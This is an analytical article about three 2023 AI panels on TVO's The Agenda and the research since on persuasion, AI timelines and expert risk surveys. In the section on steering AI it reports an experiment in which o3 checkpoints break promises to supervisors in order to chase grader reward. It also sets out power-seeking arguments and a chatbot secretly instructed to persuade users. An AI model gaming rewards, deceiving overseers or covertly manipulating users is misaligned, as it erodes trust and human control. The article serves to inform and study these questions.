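# AI panels on The Agenda with Steve Paikin: risk, hype and regulation in Canada

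## What was The Agenda, and who debated AI on it?

*The Agenda with Steve Paikin* was the nightly current affairs programme of TVO, Ontario's public broadcaster. Journalist Steve Paikin hosted it for 19 seasons, from 25 September 2006 to 27 June 2025. In the first five months of 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, the programme aired at least three panels on artificial intelligence. The eight guests differed on whether chatbots understand anything, whether AI could end humanity, and what governments should do.

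### The programme

Each hour-long episode covered no more than two topics, giving each more time than is usual on television. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Steve Paikin*, the show sometimes spent a whole episode on one subject. Paikin said that no subject of public importance is too complex for the programme.

TVO gets most of its money from the Province of Ontario and some from donors and sponsors. TVO (2025) announced in April that the show would end, describing this as a joint decision it had reached with Paikin three years earlier, when he signed his last contract. In the same release, TVO promised a successor, *The Rundown*, for the autumn. The new show seems to have started late, since a podcast directory, *Explore every episode of the podcast The Rundown*, dates the welcome clip to 6 March 2026.

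*The Agenda Ends* (Toronto Mike, 2025) quotes at length from a farewell column in which Paikin described working seven days a week, studying research, vetting questions and booking guests. A daily show also has producers, so he may not have picked the AI guests himself, but he was at least close to the decision. He told Elbayoumi (2025), in *Paikin, unplugged*, that moderating a debate should never be about the moderator.

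### What the guests were arguing about

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and so can write and hold a conversation. Such models already existed when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but ChatGPT let anybody use one by typing into a chat window. It had more than a million users within five days, according to the University of Toronto Faculty of Law's *ChatGPT is a "game changer" for artificial intelligence* (2023), and news came in January 2023 that Microsoft would invest US$10 billion in OpenAI.

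The worries that followed were of two kinds. Present-day harms are the damage AI already does or can do now, such as misinformation, unfair automated decisions and lost work. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, and in 2023 that meant a risk from systems nobody had built yet. Some of the guests took only one kind seriously. Malicious use, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm, can belong to either, depending on how much damage one thinks a person with a good enough system could do.

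### The panels

Written records with named guests exist for three panels on AI, all from 2023.

| When | Title | Guests | Field and post |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023, by the 31st | Probably "Does ChatGPT change ... everything?" | Gillian Hadfield | Law and strategic management, University of Toronto |
| | | Alison Gopnik | Psychology, University of California, Berkeley |
| | | Gary Marcus | Psychology and neural science, New York University (emeritus) |
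| February 2023 | "Is ChatGPT Conscious?" | Melanie Mitchell | Computer science, Santa Fe Institute |
| | | Robert J. Marks | Computer engineering, Baylor University |
| | | Max Tegmark | Physics, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
| 11 May 2023 | "Is AI an existential threat?" | Gillian Hadfield | As above |
| | | Pedro Domingos | Computer science, University of Washington (emeritus) |
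| | | Jérémie Harris | Co-founder of the company Gladstone AI |

Only the May date is exact. It comes from *Risk and uncertainty*, a write-up by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the University of Toronto research institute that Hadfield then directed. The January panel aired no later than January 31, when the university posted its summary.

The January title is less certain. It appears only in a video-site listing headed *Is Canada falling behind on AI?*, which gives titles and running times but no guests. The match is plausible because TVO's description of the January video puts the start of the last chapter, "Regulating AI", at 30:02, and the item in the listing runs for 31:54. If they are the same video, the chapter on regulation lasts less than two minutes.

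There may well have been more panels than these. The same listing has titles such as "Fueling Canada's AI ecosystem" and "Ontario's national AI dominance", and in spring 2024 the podcast feed, TVO's *The Agenda with Steve Paikin*, carried an item on how Ontario's AI sector performs globally. None of these entries lists a guest. A later panel with named guests, *Will technology define the future of geopolitics*, discussed AI, though its topic was power between states. In that episode, from no later than November 2024, Paikin asked whether technology had become the new battleground between states. His guests were George Takach, who had written a book on AI in the rivalry between China, Russia and America; Rachel Ziemba of the Center for a New American Security; and Bessma Momani of the University of Waterloo.

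The Agenda also seems to have ended without a retrospective panel on AI. In its last three weeks, the show looked back over its 19 seasons with panels on topics including climate, medicine, inequality and Indigenous relations. A panel on social media had four guests and ran for 37 minutes. *Explore every episode of the podcast The Rundown* lists no AI retrospective from 9 June 2025 to the end.

### Who got a seat

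Hadfield appeared twice, so the three panels had nine seats and eight people. Seven were academics. The eighth was Harris, whose company, Gladstone AI, advises on the dangers of advanced AI. Nobody who built or sold large language models for a living took part, although the panels spent a lot of time discussing the companies that do.

Hadfield worked at a university but was also a senior policy adviser at OpenAI, the company whose product had prompted the panels. The Schwartz Reisman Institute openly states this. The Rotman School of Management, the University of Toronto's business school, left the role out of the biography it printed with its transcript of the May panel, although Hadfield mentions working "with folks at OpenAI" in the transcript itself. Viewers would want to know about the tie, but it does not seem to have biased her argument in OpenAI's favour. In May she complained that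 private laboratories were making decisions that the public ought to make democratically.

Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk. In March 2023, a month after his appearance, the institute published what became known as the pause letter, which asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. By May the letter was the starting point of the debate, and Hadfield had signed it. The May panel also spent a good deal of time on the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist who had just left Google to speak about the risks of AI. Paikin asked Hadfield what Hinton meant. Hinton was a colleague of hers who sat on her institute's advisory board.

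Hadfield was the only guest with a post at a Canadian university. Six of the others worked at American universities or institutes. Harris is harder to place, but openparliament.ca lists him as a witness before the House of Commons industry committee. Canada was poorly represented for a programme that Ontario taxpayers mostly paid for, in a country with two of the field's pioneers, Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. But ChatGPT was an American product, and many of the best-known people arguing about it were American too.

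The group of experts debating AI in public was also small. Two of Paikin's February panelists were among the four experts who debated whether AI research poses an existential threat, before a sold-out hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023. According to the Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Tegmark and Bengio argued that it does, against Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta.

The more serious gap is in the kinds of work the guests did. None of the eight was there as a researcher on algorithmic bias or on labour. Nobody spoke for people affected by automated decisions, such as job applicants rejected by a screening program. No legislator appeared either, even though Parliament was then considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated AI in Canada.

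Such people were not hard to find. In December 2023 the writers' organisation PEN Canada co-sponsored an online panel, *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, that treated AI as a matter of law and human rights. The speakers included Fenwick McKelvey and Christelle Tessono. McKelvey also joined Samantha Bradshaw, Wendy Chun, Suzie Dunn and Wendy H. Wong on the Canadian podcast Wonks and War Rooms to discuss facial recognition, voice cloning and disinformation in Canadian politics. The two camps could also appear on the same programme. The AI Now Institute's *The AI apocalypse* describes a broadcast in which Bengio and the institute's director, Sarah Myers West, discussed whether warnings of catastrophe distract from the harm AI is already causing.

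*The Agenda* did not ignore those harms. Several panellists raised them, including Marcus, who spoke about misinformation, and the programme returned to them later in interviews with a single guest. In *How Artificial Intelligence is Watching Borders*, the lawyer and anthropologist Petra Molnar argued that governments were using AI to secure their borders at a profound human cost. *Can American Democracy Stare Down AI?* featured the political consultant Cory Alpert on AI in the 2024 American election year, and the composer Janal Bechthold answered a Grade 10 student's question about AI and the arts. However, no one like Molnar joined Tegmark or Harris in the studio to ask why extinction deserved the half hour.

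### How good the records are

TVO put the recordings online, and they are the only full record of the discussions. Apart from TVO's blurbs, every written account comes from someone with a tie to one of the guests.

The May episode is the best documented. The Rotman School of Management published a condensed transcript in which all three guests speak at length and Paikin's questions appear in order. The transcript is good evidence of what each guest argued, but weaker evidence of their exact words. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Paikin opened the episode by asking whether to pump the brakes on AI, but the transcript omits that question and begins with the pause letter. The two accounts also word the same remarks by Hadfield differently, though they agree on the substance. Between the end of one of Harris's answers and Paikin's next question, the transcript also contains a stray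 sentence about "the Indigenous worldview", which looks like a pull quote from another article.

The institute's summary of the same panel is much more lopsided. It quotes Hadfield at length, quotes Harris once, and mentions Domingos only in the list of guests. Domingos thought the pause letter was hysteria and opposed regulating AI as such, but anyone who read only the summary would think the panel had more or less agreed.

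That is a reason for some caution about the January panel, because the main record of it is the same type of summary from the same university. The University of Toronto Faculty of Law quotes only Hadfield directly and paraphrases Gopnik and Marcus. It also reports that the panellists agreed on several points, including that ChatGPT lacks a human kind of understanding. They may well have, but there is no second account to check this against. TVO's description of the video names only Marcus and otherwise just confirms the topics, from misinformation and plagiarism to jobs.

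The fullest account of the February discussion is a blog post, *The Agenda – Is ChatGPT Conscious?*, whose author discloses that Tegmark is "my boss". The connection doesn't seem to have biased the post much, since it covers the discussion question by question and includes Mitchell's and Marks's views, along with their objections to Tegmark. But the notes are in the author's words, so they aren't evidence of anyone's exact phrasing. The other account, Mind Matters' *Robert J. Marks Appears On "The Agenda"*, comes from the website of the Walter Bradley Center, which Marks directs. Its few sentences confirm who was there and name the broad topics, but they report only Marks's views.

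### After the show

Paikin continued to moderate discussions of AI after the programme ended. On 16 January 2026 he chaired a sold-out University of Toronto panel on how children learn, with Hinton and three educators. King and Barkhouse (2026) report in *Dr. Geoffrey Hinton on how AI can support children's learning* that he asked whether schools had worked out where AI belongs in the classroom, and the kindergarten teacher Carol Stephenson answered that nobody had. Early the same year he was guest host of *AI is here to stay*, a podcast panel on AI and the data economy produced by the communications firm Curious Public. Its guests were a data-centre executive, the founder of a firm that helps charities use AI, and a principal of Curious Public. Paikin mainly asked them whether AI would make Canadians more productive.

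## Does ChatGPT understand anything, and what harm could it do?

None of the six guests on the January and February panels seems to have argued that ChatGPT understood language the way people do. They disagreed about whether a later machine might, and about how much damage a machine could do without understanding anything.

### The January panel

Gopnik thought that "can ChatGPT think?" was the wrong question. According to the University of Toronto Faculty of Law, she compared the system to a library of information. On that view, it makes more sense to ask how well ChatGPT gives people access to what others know than to ask how clever it is. She added that a machine so good at summarising might lead us to value original human thinking more. All three guests accepted the label "cultural technology", which groups ChatGPT with writing and print. Gopnik was still discussing the idea two years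 later in Eagleman's podcast episode *What if AI is not actually intelligent?* (2025).

Marcus was more worried. He said ChatGPT makes up facts and commits basic errors of comprehension while giving an illusion of human understanding. He wanted it to carry a warning label and wanted the public to learn how to use it properly. He also feared that people would use it maliciously to generate misinformation. TVO's description of the video includes the danger of misinformation "at zero cost" and Marcus's phrase for the arrival of ChatGPT, AI's "Jurassic Park moment". Marcus made the same case in print, and a summary on Scientific American's *Gary Marcus* page includes a warning of "an avalanche of misinformation".

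Hadfield called ChatGPT a general purpose technology that people would use in every domain, much like electricity. Teachers could use it to write assignments, and researchers could use it to summarise their reading. She expected it to disrupt how universities teach and grade. She thought students and teachers should learn to use it well, but that universities would also need ways to detect cheating. She didn't want the risks to "drown out" the advances. She had discussed plagiarism in a television interview the month before, arguing that ChatGPT synthesises material and doesn't copy out exact text as a search engine does. "I don't see it as theft—I see it as social capital," she said, though she wanted the people who create the content to benefit too.

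The three also agreed that the public needed educating about ChatGPT's uses and limits. They saw a possible market for a new kind of AI that could check a statement against widely held truths.

The chapter times TVO published show how the programme divided its half hour.

| Chapter | Starts at | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 0:00 | 8:40 |
| Misinformation | 8:40 | 7:32 |
| Plagiarism | 16:12 | 7:43 |
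| Jobs | 23:55 | 6:07 |
| Regulation | 30:02 | 1:52, if the video runs for 31:54 |

The last figure assumes that this is the 31:54 video in the listing of clips from The Agenda. That looks likely, because PhilVideos, the site that reproduces the chapter times, also has a video called "Does ChatGPT Change ... Everything?" on its home page. If so, regulation would have taken up 6% of the programme, and Hadfield, a law professor, would have had to share that time with two psychologists. The guests may also have talked about rules earlier. Marcus's warning label, which is a regulatory idea, could have come up in any chapter.

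### How Marcus's worry about misinformation has held up

Marcus feared that false text would become very cheap to produce and that people would believe it. The first point is now widely accepted. There is good experimental evidence from 2026 on the second, although it concerns persuasion in general more than lies.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders argue for positions on British policy in text chats with paid survey participants. The participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat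 did, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the groups that made more claims persuaded more. The total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

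Thirteen groups is not many, and slowing an AI down changes more than the number of claims it makes. Still, this is close to what Marcus feared, because a chatbot can easily produce claims in volume. But some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so a chatbot needn't be dishonest to persuade. The AI's effect also mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again five to ten months later. By then, the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

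It is also hard to get people to read persuasive text written by AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 registered American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject. A control group received no persuasion.

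The open conversation changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed it by about 1 point, which was not statistically significant. On a finer scale made from three questions, the effect of the hidden persuasion was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

This was partly because the subject seldom came up. Velez and colleagues added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform to create more openings, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention of basic income. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because even the people who received the argument changed their views far less than those in the open conversation. That may be because they got a passing remark, typically 54 words long, in a chat about something else. Users also rated the altered chatbot as more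 biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Marcus described a flood of false articles and posts from many sources, which neither experiment quite tested. The hidden chatbot was also deliberately restrained, and a less cautious company might achieve more. Still, the two results suggest he was right that persuasive text would be cheap to produce and that readers would be poor at telling true claims from false ones. They also suggest he may have underestimated how hard it is to get people's attention. Velez and colleagues note that even a very small effect could matter in a close election.

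There is less evidence on the remedies. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. That is discouraging for warning labels, although Marcus wanted a label to cover the text's reliability as well as who wrote it. Educating the public looks more promising. Velez and colleagues cite an experiment by Reed Orchinik and David Rand in which a brief AI literacy lesson helped protect people against political persuasion by AI.

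### The February panel on understanding and consciousness

The February discussion was about consciousness. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had said current systems might be "slightly conscious", and the Google engineer Blake Lemoine had claimed Google's language model LaMDA was sentient. The main written account is the blog post on *The Agenda* by Tegmark's employee.

Mitchell held that language models do not understand language as humans do, because predicting the next word isn't enough to build a model of the world. But she saw no barrier in principle to a machine coming to understand as people do, if it had enough experience of the real world.

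Marks thought the problem went deeper, and he appealed to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, and people outside believe a fluent speaker is replying. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only follows rules for handling symbols, can give perfect answers without understanding anything. The standard reply is that the whole system of person, rulebook and room might understand Chinese even though the person does not.

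Tegmark's position is similar to that reply, since he too thought that what matters is the process and not the material that carries it out. He defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals and consciousness as having subjective experience, two things the debate tends to conflate. He said current language models probably have no experience, but he saw no reason to believe that only flesh could produce it, and he called that belief "carbon chauvinism". Engineers built aeroplanes without first copying how birds fly, and they might likewise build a mind without first working out how the brain does it.

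None of the three panelists had a test for any of this. Mitchell said current systems are not conscious because they have no complex model of themselves as agents in the world, but she admitted that no rigorous test could prove it. When the panel discussed the philosopher David Chalmers's estimate of a 20% chance of conscious AI within ten years, she declined to give a number, saying we understand our own consciousness too poorly. Marks answered with a joke about a boy who digs happily through a pile of manure, sure there must be a pony in it.

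Tegmark said that behaviour can't show whether a system is conscious and that one has to look at the processes inside it. That is a good reason to discount a chatbot's own claim to be sentient. It also makes his prediction that future systems would "almost certainly" be conscious harder to support. If consciousness depends on the right kind of information processing, the prediction requires an explanation of which kind that is, and the blogger's account doesn't show Tegmark giving one.

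### Creativity and mathematical proof

Marks also made an easier claim to check, that computers can't be creative. He said they would count as creative only when they did something beyond the programmer's explanation or intent. His deeper argument drew on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can solve certain problems, such as deciding, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Marks put love, consciousness and creativity in the same class, as things no algorithm can reproduce.

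By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. We would call a person who did that creative. Whether the systems pass Marks's own test depends on how one interprets it. Their developers intended them to prove theorems, but didn't know the proofs beforehand and couldn't have explained how to find them. A strict reader could say that the programmers intended the success. But on that reading no useful result could count as creative, so we couldn't use the test to learn anything about computers.

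The proofs do not contradict Turing. If a theorem follows from a given set of axioms, a computer that lists every possible proof and checks each one will eventually find a proof of it, though the search could outlast the universe. Turing therefore never ruled out finding such proofs by computer, and the AI systems have found them in a reasonable time. Marks still has to show that some other kind of creativity is beyond computation, which Turing's theorem alone doesn't establish.

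Gopnik's library comparison suited the ChatGPT of January 2023 well enough, but it is also dated now, because a library holds only what somebody has already written.

A proof is no evidence that the prover felt love or was conscious. The same caution applies to empathy, which Mind Matters lists with creativity and consciousness among the things Marks considers unique to humans. In a separate experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI and professional fundraisers each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The people who talked to the AI gave more and rated it as more empathetic than the fundraisers. Marks could fairly reply that seeming to care is not the same as caring, and Tegmark's rule about behaviour supports him on this point.

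### Tegmark's 50% estimate

After a question about whether people are just computers made out of meat, Tegmark put the chance that machines will kill all humans within the next few decades at 50%. The blogger did not record any explanation of how he reached that number.

Tegmark explained why the danger doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. A chess program can beat a person without wanting to win or enjoying it, because only the quality of its moves matters. By his definitions, a machine could be extremely good at accomplishing goals while experiencing nothing, and it would be dangerous if those goals conflicted with human survival. Consciousness still mattered to him because, if machines replace us, he would want them to be able to experience the beauty of the universe and not be "zombies". He found it strange that society had held back from human cloning on ethical grounds while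 pressing ahead with AI.

Mitchell called Tegmark's estimate a bit pessimistic and said that people misusing the machines deserved more attention than machines getting out of control. Many examples since then support her view. Velez and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and they use this to illustrate the fear that a company could steer what millions of people believe. But Mitchell's answer is mostly about which risk deserves more attention. People could both misuse AI badly and lose control of it, so her point doesn't show that Tegmark's estimate is wrong, or by how much.

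Marks thought the discussion was far too pessimistic. He saw language models as the latest fad in a long history of worries about technology that included computer viruses, deepfakes and robots taking people's jobs. That history is weaker evidence than it looks. Viruses and deepfakes did a lot of harm, though they didn't end humanity, and if any technology had, nobody would be left to include it in the history.

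The last question was whether anyone should build AI that might one day be superintelligent. Marks said that designers are ethically responsible for making sure an AI does what it is told, and users for what they tell it to do. He also warned that if the West did not win the AI race, an adversary would. That warning is a little hard to reconcile with calling language models a fad, because a technology worth racing a rival for could presumably do serious damage in the rival's hands.

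## Is AI an existential threat, and how did Paikin run that debate?

Three months after Tegmark gave humanity even odds of survival, Paikin asked Hadfield, Domingos and Harris whether AI could cause human extinction. Harris thought the danger was real enough to prepare for. Domingos found it hard to take seriously, and Hadfield was more worried about AI disrupting markets and institutions. The main source for their arguments is the condensed transcript from the Rotman School of Management.

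### The pause letter and Hinton's warning

Two events prompted the discussion. The first was the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March 2023. It covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. Then, at the start of May, Hinton left Google, which the Associated Press covered in *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023). Paikin read out Hinton's remark that projecting the progress of the last five years forwards is "scary". DW traces the remark to an interview with the New York Times.

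Paikin described the letter as a call for a pause on "AI development", but the signatories wrote that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general. A week later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that people could keep using systems already on the market.

The difference matters for Domingos's first objection, which was to ask why anyone would want a cure for cancer later when they could have it sooner. A laboratory using existing models to look for cancer drugs could have continued its work during the pause. Domingos could still say that a bigger model might find the cure faster, but then the pause would delay only one kind of model, which is much less than losing six months of research. Nobody in the transcript points this out, not even Hadfield, who had signed the letter.

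Nobody defended the pause itself, either. Hadfield said she signed the letter so that people would have "these very conversations", not because she thought it essential to stop. Harris does not say in the transcript whether he supported the pause. The letter did start the conversation Hadfield wanted, but the laboratories didn't pause. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that companies were still rushing to build more powerful systems.

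### Harris's case for preparing

Harris's argument about losing control of AI goes roughly like this:

1. In about three years, developers had come much closer to human-level AI, largely by adding data and processing power to techniques they already had.
2. More of the same might produce systems as capable as people, or more so.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and more options, and a capable enough system will recognise this and act on it.
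4. People could therefore lose control of such a system even if nobody gave it a hostile goal.

Researchers call the third step power-seeking. Harris didn't treat any of this as certain, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify preparing for superhuman AI if it was even a "ballpark possibility".

His worry about malicious use depends on far fewer assumptions. The more powerful a system is, the more damage a person can do with it, even if it never escapes control. He said that China had already used AI to interfere in Taiwan's elections, and that people who couldn't code were using it to produce malware.

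Harris said there was a body of evidence for power-seeking, but in the transcript he names no particular study. The theory is easier to assess. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reproduces a well-known version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but the objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the other variables to extreme values because the objective does not penalise this. If people care about one of those variables, they may get a terrible result from a system that did exactly what they asked. A hospital AI told only to cut waiting times, for example, might send patients home too early. Russell adds that a capable system will also try to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both help it with its task.

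### Domingos and the steering wheel

Domingos answered with a line from LeCun: "But AIs don't want anything." He said a machine learning system may do things that nobody predicted, but it does them to optimise an objective function that people chose, which he called AI's "steering wheel". He also argued that AI is for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

Russell's argument already accepts most of this, since the danger he describes comes from what people left out of the objective. Like Tegmark's chess program, the system needs no desires of its own. The point about checking is a better reply, and it works well for something like a timetable. But a business strategy, or an AI's account of its own work, is much harder to check, and people would want a human-level AI to do jobs like these.

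There is now some experimental evidence on whether developers can steer AI. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and the training reinforces whatever scored well. A model may learn to do what its developers intended or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both usually lead to the same behavior, so it is hard to tell which one the model has learned.

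In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They used an AI to write thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

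The models were unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run with no safety training. Late in the run, the model broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend with harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use.

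Domingos could claim some support here, since the model was pursuing a score that people had set up. But it did so against what it had learned its developers wanted, and this got worse as training continued, so people could not rely on it the way a driver relies on a steering wheel.

The result is weaker evidence for Harris, because pleasing a grader is not the same as gathering power. Højmark and colleagues say only that such a model might eventually try to seize control of the reward process, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

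Domingos worried that needless restrictions would do a lot of harm, and he thought the biggest problem with AI at the time was "incompetent, stupid AI" making decisions that hurt people. His remedy was to make AI smarter. That makes sense for a screening program that rejects good job applicants by mistake, but less sense for malicious use, which he also called the real risk, because smarter AI helps criminals too. His answer to malicious use was "AI cops", which assumed that the police would make better use of the technology than criminals.

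### Hadfield's worry about institutions

Hadfield doubted that an AI would develop its own goals and set out to kill everyone. She was more worried about autonomous agents, AI systems that act without a person approving each step. She said such agents were already trading on financial markets and reviewing job candidates, and asked how anyone would ensure that more of them didn't "wreak havoc" on financial, economic and social systems.

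This worry applies even if no agent is superhuman, seeks power or does its job badly. For example, if many trading programs each sensibly sell when prices fall, they can cause a crash together. Making each program smarter, as Domingos proposed, might not prevent that.

Although Hadfield had signed the pause letter, she was closer to Domingos than to Harris on the question in the episode's title. Domingos said he agreed with her that "Terminator concerns" were distracting from malicious use. This overstated her position a little, because she had mentioned malicious use only briefly before turning to institutions. She also agreed with him about the benefits of AI and shared his view that governments would need AI to regulate AI.

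But Hadfield agreed with Harris that AI was different from earlier technologies and that governments couldn't simply wait to see how it turned out. All three took malicious use seriously. They might have had a productive discussion of it, but it never became the main subject.

### What AI researchers thought

Harris and Domingos both appealed to expert opinion. Harris cited a recent poll in which 48% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic risk from AI". He asked the audience to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it thought it had a 10% chance of crashing. Domingos said that most AI researchers do not think AI poses an existential threat.

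Harris's figure comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Five months after the panel, Grace, Stewart and colleagues put the same question to a much larger group in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

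| | AI Impacts | Grace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | June–August 2022 | October 2023 |
| People contacted | About 4,271 authors from two AI conferences | 18,459 authors from five AI conferences and a journal |
| Replies | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Answered this question | 559 | 2,704 |
| Median chance of "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |
| Gave it at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

Harris had the number right, but he left out the assumption that the machines would exist, so someone who doubts that anyone will ever build them could still have answered 10%. He also left out that a quarter of respondents put the chance of the worst outcome at zero.

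His plane comparison is also a bit unfair. Aircraft engineers can draw on tests and crash records, but these researchers were guessing about a machine that didn't exist. On average, they also gave a 24% probability to an extremely good outcome, so a closer comparison would be an experimental treatment that might cure or kill the patient. Still, even if the 10% was only a hunch, most people would want to know why the engineers were worried before boarding the plane.

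Whether Domingos was right depends on what he meant by a threat. If he meant that extinction is likely, most researchers agreed with him that AI isn't one. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. About 55% also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, much as Domingos argued.

But if he meant that most researchers thought the risk was negligible, he was wrong. In the same survey, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 70% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks.

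The researchers were also divided on power-seeking. In 2022, 58% thought Russell's argument pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 27% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how likely at least some leading AI systems were to have each of 11 traits by 2043. Respondents rated taking "actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

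Both men could have cited other figures to support their views. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked 373 machine learning researchers a similar question in 2019. The researchers' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, according to AI Impacts, which would have helped Domingos. Harris could have cited AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, which reports that the share of researchers who gave the worst outcome a probability of 50% or more rose from 3% to 9% in six years.

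Wording also affected the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. The median estimate was 5% for AI causing this by any route, but 10% for AI causing it because people couldn't control it, even though the first includes the second and so must be at least as likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the same gap had appeared in 2022. AI Impacts suggested then that it could be noise, or that people find a more specific scenario more plausible. Noise is a less convincing explanation now that the gap has appeared twice.

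The surveys are therefore decent evidence that many researchers took the risk seriously, but they can't reliably establish how large it is. Grace and colleagues checked for response bias and found nothing likely to change the results much, so the low response rates are less worrying than they look.

### How far off is human-level AI?

Domingos expected human-level AI eventually, but said it was "still very far" away. That was a respectable view in 2023. The combined forecast in the survey that October gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116.

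Later progress has undermined this view. The same researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, but it took about three. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had also expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. The leaders of AI companies mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

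Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026) now predict, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their biggest reason is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping with the research.

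These are forecasts, and the group has had to revise its views before. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario. Lifland and colleagues published the November update in a hurry and warned that it might contain modelling errors. Other forecasters have also moved their dates, and Mowshowitz (2026) covers several of them, along with many sceptics, in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Still, "very far" was wrong even if the November forecast is several years too early.

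That helps the second step of Harris's argument much more than the third. Superhuman AI could arrive soon and still do what people want.

### How Paikin ran the discussion

Paikin spoke 15 times in the transcript. He put four questions to Hadfield, four to Domingos and five to Harris, and left two open to the panel. He didn't say whether he thought AI was dangerous. He usually took a point from one guest, or from an absent expert, and asked another guest to respond to it.

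The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that the panel opened with a question about pumping the brakes. The transcript omits the question, but it explains why Hadfield and Domingos both begin by talking about going "too fast". It was an accessible opening, but it started the panel on speed rather than extinction, and the two questions can have different answers, as they did for Hadfield. Paikin didn't ask directly about existential risk until his sixth turn.

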